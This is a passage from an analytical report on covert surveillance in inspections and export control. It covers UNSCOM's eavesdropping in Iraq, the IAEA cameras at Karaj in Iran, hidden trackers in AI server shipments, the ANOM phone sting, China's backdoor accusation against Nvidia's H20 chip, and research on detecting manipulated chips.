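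Ekeus later offered partial support. In a 2002 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that governments helping with the listening had been tempted to use it for "extracurricular" purposes, and that some had made "clumsy efforts" to do so. He said these efforts harmed UNSCOM's credibility and produced nothing of value for those responsible. He did not name a government or mention the cameras. That September, however, Iraq's foreign minister sent the UN a newspaper report in which Ekeus accused the Americans of using UNSCOM for espionage (Sabri, 2002, *Letter dated 2 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*).

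Some of the other sources had reasons to make the affair look worse. The first stories relied on sources in Annan's office, and people close to the UN told Lippman and Goshko that Annan's advisers wanted to get rid of Butler, whom Iraq, Russia and China detested. Ritter had resigned after accusing the administration of undermining inspections. His book claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it, but he did not prove all his claims.

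The official denials were narrow. James Rubin, the State Department spokesman, said the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to gather information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime." As Lippman and Goshko observed, this did not rule out an operation that looked for weapons and also produced intelligence for other uses. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, hitting the headquarters of organisations that UNSCOM had studied and the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's personal security. Lynch could not establish whether the intercepts were used to help choose the targets.

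### How much the spying mattered

The press investigations appeared after the inspectors had left, so they cannot explain why Iraq stopped cooperating. Baghdad had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years. In an October 1997 letter circulated by the United Nations (1997), it said the Americans' behaviour had become "clearly threatening to Iraq's national security." At the end of that month it announced it would expel UNSCOM's American staff, and it kept them out for three weeks, according to President Clinton's report to Congress. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, also demanded an end to the U-2 flights, which he said spied on the leadership, as the British government's Iraq Inquiry recounted. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

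Iraq was already hiding equipment in 1991, five years before UNSCOM began eavesdropping, and UNSCOM eavesdropped because of that concealment. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam had tried to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons while seeking relief from sanctions by appearing to cooperate. A government with that aim would have resisted inspectors even if they had not been spying.

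By the late 1990s, however, Iraq had little left to hide. A UN panel led by Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles and overseen or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone, but that important questions remained, especially about biological weapons. Hans Blix, who led the later inspections, said in the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that UNSCOM had destroyed most of what it found by the end of 1994.

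That makes the obstruction of the following years harder to explain. Blix wondered whether the cause was pride or a wish to keep enemies guessing, and recalled Iraqi quibbling over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty. Fear for Saddam's life is at least as plausible an explanation. Inspectors looking for concealed weapons had to study the people who guarded him, at a time when Washington wanted him removed from power. The eavesdropping gave that fear a factual basis, even if it did not create it. Iraq could have suspected the operation, since it had bugged the inspectors' rooms.

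The espionage reports did more damage in the Security Council. France, Russia and China already wanted to lift the sanctions and replace the search for old weapons with monitoring. On 4 February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control analyst who also contributed to the Carnegie report, judged that UNSCOM lost the Council's support because of its special relationship with Washington and its reported part in espionage, which "precipitated its demise." He also blamed divisions in the Council that dated from the mid-1990s. Iraq had already stopped UNSCOM's work, but the reports made it much harder to argue for sending UNSCOM back.

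### Rules for the next inspectors

On 17 December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to 0, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). Amorim's panel had advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and UNMOVIC adopted that rule for most of its staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. Experts paid by governments could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.

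Blix, a Swede and former head of the IAEA, became chairman of UNMOVIC and submitted his plan in April 2000. Only he and one other official would receive intelligence from governments and decide whether it was useful. The plan required this flow to be "one-way only." *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) connected this rule to the allegations of January 1999.

Ekeus thought a strict one-way rule would fail because governments cannot judge their own sources unless they hear whether their information was accurate. He wanted a confidential exchange between the inspectors and each government that supplied intelligence. Jessica Mathews, in the same Carnegie report, also called for two-way sharing, but she warned Washington against using the inspectors' access for anything else. Blix's plan was more limited and allowed some dialogue with governments, to clarify what they had sent.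 There is still a case for a one-way rule, because an inspector who tells an intelligence agency that its tip about a bunker was wrong also tells it something about the bunker.

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until the autumn of 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Despite the new staffing rules, Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan still publicly accused the inspectors in early December of working for the CIA and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, according to Dawn's *Iraq brands inspectors US spies* (2002). But after letting them in, Iraq never denied them access, whereas it had often denied access to UNSCOM. Blix thought his less confrontational approach had helped. The threat of invasion probably helped more, so the episode is a poor test of the staffing rules.

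Blix considered UNMOVIC proof that inspectors could accept help from intelligence agencies and stay independent of them. The agencies' help was of little use. His inspectors visited many sites that governments had suggested and found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

### The cameras at Karaj

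In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran suspended the extra inspections the deal required. The IAEA's cameras kept recording under a special arrangement, but Iran would hand over the recordings only if the parties restored the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Some cameras were in a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

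On 23 June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack damaged the workshop. Iran blamed Israel, which declined to comment. The attack destroyed one of the four cameras, and Iran removed them all. Iran did not let the agency examine them until 4 September, when inspectors found that one camera's data storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called this "simply absurd," and Daily Sabah (2021) noted that Tehran had offered no evidence. On 17 December he showed reporters in Vienna one of the agency's cameras. The cameras sit in sealed cases designed to reveal tampering, and they encrypt and authenticate their images so the agency can detect substituted ones.

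The February arrangement also counted against Iran's theory, because the recordings stayed in Iran and the agency had received no pictures from Karaj for four months before the attack. Someone could still have hidden a transmitter in a camera, and neither Grossi's assurance nor the seals could rule that out for a suspicious host. Iran said it would not allow replacement cameras until its own experts had completed technical and security checks, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

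Iran and the agency reached an agreement on 15 December. Under the terms published by The Jerusalem Post, the agency would give Iran a sample camera and technical information, which Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse in the presence of inspectors. The agency would then install new cameras by the end of the month. START inspectors had also let the host examine their equipment, but under rules agreed before any dispute arose. At Karaj, Iran and the agency took almost six months to agree on the check, during which the agency had no cameras in the workshop.

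Examining a new camera could reassure Iran about the replacements, but it could not show what the old cameras had contained or recover the lost footage. Grossi said on 17 December that he doubted the footage had simply vanished. Iran's nuclear organisation replied that the sabotage had destroyed it, according to Daily Sabah. The new cameras were useful only briefly. On 19 January 2022 Iran told the agency that it would make the centrifuge parts at Esfahan instead, Sawt Beirut International reported.

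The IAEA could offer to let Iran take apart a camera because it knew what was inside. If The Washington Post's account of Iraq is right, UNSCOM could not have vouched for its relay equipment, and its officials would have been sincere when they denied that it held anything extra. Iran's suspicion was therefore not unreasonable in principle. But Iran accused the IAEA without evidence, which left the agency to prove a negative, much as Nvidia had to when China questioned its chips in 2025. Iran also faced no obvious consequences for the months in which nobody could watch the workshop.

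### Iran after the strikes of 2025

In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran, which then removed 27 more of the agency's cameras. On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules that let the agency check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Iranian officials said that Grossi's reporting had prepared the way for the strikes. Iranian media also claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, citing documents that outsiders could not verify.

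On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left the country two days later. The law made their return conditional on the security of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists.

Nearly a year and a half later, Iran had still not let the agency into the bombed sites. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

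The gap matters most for Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but it has not verified the stockpile since the June 2025 bombing. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first declared that same month. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the strikes began, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

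Both sides restated their positions in November 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran told the agency it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks. It said it would return to full compliance when conditions allowed.

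Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what it learned. Tehran has an obvious interest in keeping the state of its stockpile secret, and these objections help it do so. But the risk exists even without a hidden device or a dishonest inspector, because if the agency found the uranium and reported its location, the report would go to a board on which the United States sits. Sealed cameras and neutral staff can prevent unauthorised leaks, but they cannot stop a government from using information it is entitled to receive.

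## Trackers hidden in shipments of AI servers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, the computers that hold AI chips, because they thought the servers were likely to end up in China. This was a law enforcement operation, and unlike the inspectors in Iraq and Iran, the investigators did not risk losing a treaty partner's cooperation.

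### What the sources described

*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, the full story as reprinted in The Citizen, relies mainly on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. They said trackers were used only in shipments under investigation and could help build cases against people who profit from breaking the export controls. Five others who worked in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contained Nvidia and AMD chips. All seven spoke anonymously.

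The supply-chain sources said the trackers were typically in the packaging. They did not know who had installed them or where along the route. Two of the sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers.

None of the seven people mentioned a tracker inside a chip. A tracker in the packaging leaves the processor unchanged, cannot read what the chip computes, and is thrown away with the box. A tracker inside a server is harder to justify, because someone has opened the buyer's equipment and added a part, as the NSA did with routers. The trackers reportedly only gave a location, but a buyer who found one would have to trust that it did nothing else.

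Reuters could not find out how often the authorities used trackers in chip investigations or when they started. Its sources said that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, was typically involved, and that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes took part. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to place trackers in shipments, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. Nvidia, which had not been accused of installing trackers itself, said that it does not "install secret tracking devices in our products", according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). According to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded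 secret GPS trackers*, the government had not officially confirmed the practice.

### Warrants, consent and the courts

American agents have used trackers in export cases for decades, for example to follow aircraft parts. In 1985, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it.

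One source said agents today sometimes get a warrant from a judge and sometimes rely on administrative approval. A warrant makes it easier to use the results as evidence. If the company shipping the goods is not a suspect, agents may ask for its consent to place the tracker, but they can also place it without the company's knowledge.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* takes a stricter view of the law, arguing that agents need either a warrant or the company's consent. It cites *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device they had attached to it. The Court did not decide whether every such search requires a warrant. *United States v. Karo* (1984) is closer to a shipment of servers. Drug agents had put a radio beeper in a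 can of ether with the consent of the informant who was selling it. The Court allowed the delivery but held that the agents needed a warrant to monitor the beeper inside a private home. If judges applied the same reasoning to servers, the manufacturer's consent before a sale would help prosecutors, and a tracker that agents added after the customer owned the servers would be easier to challenge.

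Defendants have challenged searches in export cases. Qin, who was convicted of conspiring to commit export violations, argued on appeal that border agents had no good reason to seize his laptop and phone. He lost, according to Export Compliance Daily's *1st Circuit Says CBP Had Reasonable Suspicion Chinese National Violated Export Laws* (2023). But EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) mentions a decision excluding key evidence in one of five chip-smuggling prosecutions, without identifying the case.

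A judge can review the use of a tracker in a criminal trial, a check that no court applied to the NSA's choice of which routers to alter. But this review happens only if there is a prosecution. If agents track a shipment that turns out to be lawful, its owner may never learn of the tracking and so cannot challenge it.

### Prosecutions up to December 2026

A search of court papers and press reports up to early December 2026 found no AI chip prosecution in which the US government acknowledged hiding a tracker. The closest is a Los Angeles case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a California company called ALX Solutions. In August 2025 the US Department of Justice announced their arrest for allegedly exporting controlled chips to China. The affidavit quotes a message telling Yang to check some Nvidia-based servers for a tracker and to "look for it carefully". The message shows that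 people in the trade feared trackers before Reuters published its story, but it doesn't show that these servers contained one.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), by a Commerce Department special agent, describes in detail the investigation behind a Houston case. In May 2025 a logistics company's representative told agents about pallets of Nvidia equipment in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went there and watched workers cover the Nvidia labels with labels for a brand that apparently did not exist. Agents took the goods, worth about $30 million. The would-be recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen them. They sent six people to check that everything was there, then paid $1 million into a bank account the government had set up.

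According to Fox, Benlin Yuan, who headed a Virginia technology company, organised that inspection. One of Yuan's employees was an informant and alerted agents to another batch of 85 Nvidia chips worth about $663,000. Fox wrote that agents "tracked the shipment" from Virginia to New Jersey, but did not say how. They may not have needed a tracking device, because the informant had sent them a photograph of the shipping document.

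The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China through a Southeast Asian company. One of the other two men, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third man is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

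On 1 October 2026 agents arrested another Californian, Greg Lui, over server shipments worth more than $300 million. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a Commerce official said his bureau was committed to "using all lawful means", which could include trackers, though he did not mention them.

The silence has several possible explanations. Agents may have used few trackers, or used them only to find out where to look and then built the case from messages, bank records and witnesses, with no need to mention the device at trial. Guilty pleas also end cases before the defence has tested all the evidence. The argument that courts prevent abuse of this kind of surveillance is therefore still largely untested for AI chips.

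In a Houston chip smuggling prosecution, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the disclosure of White House records about President Trump's deals to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. He reasoned that the president was in effect part of the prosecution team, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Hoyt withdrew the order and delayed the trial in June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported.

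### The ANOM phones

The FBI's ANOM operation is a case of covert monitoring that reached court. ANOM was an encrypted messaging app on phones that circulated among criminals. The FBI took control of the app during its development, and a backdoor in it forwarded users' messages to police in Australia and the United States. *AN0M in the High Court* (Balani, 2026) explains that each time a user pressed "send", the app created a second message containing a copy of the first and some added data. Between October 2018 and June 2021, 921 of the phones circulated in Australia. The app had more than 11,000 users worldwide, and the Australian police collected about 28 million messages, according to iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting*.

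Police revealed the operation themselves in June 2021 and began making arrests, which later passed 390 in Australia. They had always needed to reveal it, because prosecutors could make little use of the messages unless a court could see them and hear how police had obtained them. Crypto AG's operation, by contrast, was useful to its owners only while it stayed secret.

Defendants argued that the police had gathered the messages unlawfully, but the South Australian Supreme Court and the state's Court of Appeal rejected the argument, according to AAP's *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting*. In late 2024, with the dispute heading for Australia's highest court, the federal parliament passed a law confirming that the collection had been lawful. Two of the accused challenged the law, saying that it interfered with the courts, but the High Court unanimously upheld it in October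 2025 (*CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia*, 2025). *55 New Arrests Made in Operation Ironside in AN0M App Sting* (Apostol, 2025) reported the following month that South Australian police had arrested 55 more people and that some prominent defendants had pleaded guilty since the ruling.

The prosecutors won with the help of a law that, according to Davis (2025) in *The High Court of Australia Paves the Way*, parliament adopted rapidly to remove obstacles to using the evidence. Public scrutiny of a secret method is worth less if the government can change the rules while the case is under way, even though trial judges still decide the facts of each case.

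ANOM was far more intrusive than a tracker because it copied everything its users wrote. But it was easier to isolate, since the police controlled the whole product and could shut it down afterwards without harming a legitimate business. Dell and Super Micro sell the same servers to hospitals, banks and foreign governments, so a tracker in one suspicious shipment can worry customers who had nothing to do with it.

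### Catching smugglers who have beaten open checks

Smugglers would remove a tracker they knew about, and the Super Micro indictment suggests they can fool other open checks too. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that Sun and others swapped serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection that December, and that Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. A tracker hidden from everyone on the buyer's side could have exposed the alleged deceptions.

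Trackers also work in the part of the journey that American officials see least. EconoTimes describes shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a licence at the time. The paperwork looked valid when the shipments left the United States, so a port inspector would have found nothing wrong. The offence became visible only when the goods were shipped onward.

Some resellers already knew about the tactic, and two based in China told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted servers for trackers. But smugglers who know about trackers still do not know which shipments contain them, so they have to search every delivery, which takes time. The risk of being tracked may also put off some buyers. Nobody outside the government can say whether the tactic has reduced smuggling.

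Investigators can track only shipments they already suspect, which keeps the practice narrow enough to defend but means that trackers will not reveal a smuggling route nobody has noticed. Trackers show only where a shipment went, so prosecutors still have to prove who sent it there and that the sender knew this was illegal. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a broader and fully public measure, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The licence requirement lets officials question a buyer before the servers leave.

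### Suspicion among other buyers

Trackers keep operating in other countries after they leave the United States, and Reuters did not report whether any foreign government had agreed to this. Honest resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may handle tracked goods without knowing it. If they find a device, they cannot tell whether the authorities suspect them, their supplier or their customer.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, quickly used the report to criticize American hardware in general. In the commentary *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) acknowledged that the trackers were in targeted shipments, but presented them and a US bill to require location checks on exported chips as parts of the same campaign. Zeng also mentioned that Chinese regulators had just questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. The commentary warned that customers would go elsewhere if they saw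 American chips as "Trojan horses for surveillance", but offered no evidence that any had left.

Xinhua had an interest in blurring the difference between a tracker in a cardboard box and a backdoor in a processor. The US government made this easier by neither confirming that it hid trackers nor publishing rules that would have shown foreign buyers how limited the practice was. Without identifying any shipment, it could have explained when agents need a warrant and ruled out altering the chips.

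The US government has reasoned in much the same way about Chinese products. Reuters' *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025) notes that the United States banned new telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms in 2022, and turned to Chinese-made cars and trucks in January 2025. In both cases it acted on what the equipment might be used for, without waiting for proof of a hidden device. Chinese officials who read about trackers inside Dell servers had firmer grounds for suspicion than the US government did, even though the trackers were aimed at smugglers.

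## China's charge that Nvidia's H20 chip held a backdoor

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks before Reuters reported on the trackers in server shipments, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that outsiders could track its H20 AI chip and switch it off remotely. Nvidia had developed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in late 2023. The company denied the charge the same day. By early December 2026 neither side had publicly proved its case, and the suspicion had spread to the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington had since allowed Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers.

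### What the regulator published

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and submit relevant materials, Fortune (2025) reported. The CAC cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which translates most of the statement, adds that a summons does not usually count as a penalty under Chinese law.

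The CAC gave two reasons for its suspicion. American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), and unnamed American AI experts had described the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Neither is technical evidence. The lawmakers' demand, if anything, counts against the charge, since they would hardly need to require tracking by law if the chips already reported their position. The experts' opinion would have carried more weight if the CAC had named them or explained what they had examined. The CAC did not identify any H20 that had sent out its location or stopped working on command.

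The CAC may have been thinking of Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has also designed chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster was talking about components that a tracking system could use, though in Beijing his remark could easily have sounded like an admission. Harack and colleagues describe one such component, a private key fixed in the hardware of Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H20. The key lets a chip prove its identity, which any reliable location check requires. Someone would still have to write the software that performs the check and get it running on the owner's machines. Nvidia has said that it cannot track its products after selling them.

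Some Chinese commentary was more careful than the headlines. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed only what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

### Nvidia's reply

On the evening of the summons, Nvidia emailed the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". The following month its security chief, David Reber, published his longer statement against backdoors and kill switches. He had to persuade Beijing that Nvidia's chips had no such features, and Washington that it should not order Nvidia to add them.

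Reber argued that a secret control would be dangerous no matter who installed it. Nvidia's processors run hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI, and a hacker who discovered the control could use it against any of them. He recalled that governments and companies had worked together to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in ordinary computer processors, and he thought it perverse to create a new flaw on purpose. He also cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers had found basic weaknesses.

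Reber anticipated the objection that people already accept phones they can locate or erase remotely. He answered that the phone's owner chooses to use those features. He compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

That argument is stronger against hidden controls than open ones, because it depends on whether the owner knows about the control and consents to it. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia has since introduced optional software that can verify a chip's location, which meets Reber's test as long as it stays optional. The Chip Security Act, still pending in Congress, would require location checks.

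The post is indirect evidence about the H20. Reber gave good reasons why Nvidia would not want to build a backdoor and stated flatly that it had not built one. He wrote that product security depends partly on "independent validation" but did not name any outside body that had examined the chip.

### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese officials discouraged companies from using the H20 while the dispute was still unresolved. On 10 August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and reminded readers that they could choose not to buy it, Arab News reported. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging its use. The notices took the strongest position against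 using it for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese industry experts soon predicted that demand might disappoint, partly because of persistent cybersecurity concerns, according to *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

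The terms of sale gave those concerns a more concrete basis. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips had to travel to the United States before going to China. Trump wanted the US government to receive 25% of the proceeds. American law does not allow a direct fee on exports, so the government collected the money as a tariff when the chips entered the country. A January 2026 rule from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, also required an independent third party to test the chips in the United States to verify their "performance and security". Tom's Hardware noted that the detour also benefited Washington by creating a trail that American inspectors could check.

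A May 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah described concern in Beijing that someone might tamper with the chips or plant hidden vulnerabilities in them in transit. Its sources saw the detour mainly as a way around the legal obstacle, and no public evidence suggests that anyone altered an H200. The worry was still reasonable, because the NSA had altered Cisco routers during delivery. The H200s had to pass through American hands, and someone unknown to the buyer handled them at a stop on the way. A security test that satisfies US officials does little to reassure a customer that distrusts the US government.

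Chinese customs officers were told in January to block H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that shipments had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

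Beijing began to allow limited imports that summer. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips were arriving, but that most of each company's allowance from Washington, by then reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, roughly a tenth of that allowance, while some 600,000 chips were held in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval.

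On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Security, industrial policy or both

The timing of the summons made many people doubt that security was the real reason. It came about two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its effective ban on H20 sales, when Chinese chipmakers again faced a stronger competitor. Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips before the American controls tightened. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that Beijing was holding back purchases of the H200 because it was "trying to keep their investment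 focused on their own domestic industry". Lutnick was hardly neutral, since his department had approved the sales, but Reuters' sources in China also described a fear that imports would weaken the push for homegrown chips.

The pattern of restrictions is consistent with both a fear of espionage and a wish to protect domestic industry. A government that feared espionage would keep the chips away from its ministries and armed forces first, and the August 2025 notices did put most weight on that kind of work. A government protecting its own industry would ration the chips everywhere, admitting just enough to keep its internet companies competitive, which fairly describes the H200 licences. The CCTV account's remark that the H20 was not advanced enough has nothing to do with backdoors. Keeping most of the H200s outside the mainland also makes little sense as a defence against backdoors, since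 a hidden function would work as well in a Chinese company's data centre abroad, though that centre might hold less sensitive data.

Dependence on a foreign supplier is itself a security problem. In 2026 China's cabinet issued two sets of rules on supply-chain security, which prompted officials to look for foreign dependencies throughout critical technology. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, complaining that Washington eases its controls for a while and "then revokes the licenses". The article discusses the end of shipments at length but never mentions backdoors. Even without secret circuitry, a supplier that can stop deliveries without giving a reason has much of the power that people fear from a kill switch, although chips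 already delivered keep working.

None of this shows that the H20 had no backdoor, because a government can make a true accusation for self-interested reasons. But it makes the accusation weaker evidence of a backdoor, because Beijing would have had reason to raise the subject whether or not it had found anything.

### Why opening a chip would not have settled it

Proving the charge would have been easier than disproving it. If Chinese engineers had found a remote shutdown function in the H20, they could have triggered it in front of witnesses. China had many H20s, skilled laboratories and a strong incentive to embarrass Nvidia, yet no such demonstration had become public sixteen months after the summons. That counts somewhat in Nvidia's favour, but it is not decisive. The Swiss army's signals office spent a year examining a rigged Crypto AG machine, guided by an insider's account, and could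 not prove it was rigged. A state that found a backdoor might also keep quiet to learn how the other side used it.

Nvidia had to show that the H20 had no backdoor, which is harder than showing that one exists, and opening up chips would not have proved it. The Oxford study by Harack and colleagues found that nobody can map a chip this complex without destroying it, or prove that the chips still in the racks are identical to the one destroyed. According to the study, even destructive mapping may not be feasible at this scale.

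The study attributes this problem to the complexity of modern chips. Engineers can reliably image older, simpler chips with a single layer and much larger features, so a state could insist on using those for sensitive work. They would be slower, and the difference would probably be greatest in AI computing, where recent generations have improved the most. The alternative is for both sides to watch the chip being designed and made. Nvidia and TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets that this access could reveal, so the study predicts that they and their governments would resist.

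Giving Chinese inspectors the H20's design files would have met the same resistance. The IAEA resolved its dispute with Iran over the cameras at Karaj by agreeing to supply a sample camera and technical information, but the agency was not Iran's commercial competitor. Nvidia would have had to give its most valuable property to a country whose companies are trying to replace Nvidia, and American export controls would probably have forbidden the transfer.

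### Comparing chips with their design files

If Nvidia had handed over the files, the next task would have been to check that the chips matched them. Researchers in Germany and Belgium published the best-known open test of this in 2023. In the abstract of their preprint (IACR, 2022), they complained of a "glaring lack" of public case studies that described the whole process and released the data.

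Endres Puschner and his colleagues worked with four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Thorben Moos had designed the chips, so the team also had the design files. Finished chips are hard to alter, so Moos changed the files instead, creating 40 places where they no longer matched the chips. His colleagues then looked for these differences without knowing where they were or what form they took. They removed material from the chips chemically and mechanically, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare the images with the files one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made block of circuitry that performs one logical operation.

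The team found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The search caught every change in the three older generations but missed three in the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, an error rate of about one in 3,000, which Puschner considered very good. But that is more than 13 false alarms for each real change it found, and anyone checking a suspicious chip would have to work through all of them. The team hoped that cleaner rooms, microscopes built for chips and better software would catch the three it missed.

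A later paper, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), applied a new method to the same images. It missed none of the changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It did worse on the 65-nanometre chip because the software misidentified bright blemishes in the images as parts of the circuit.

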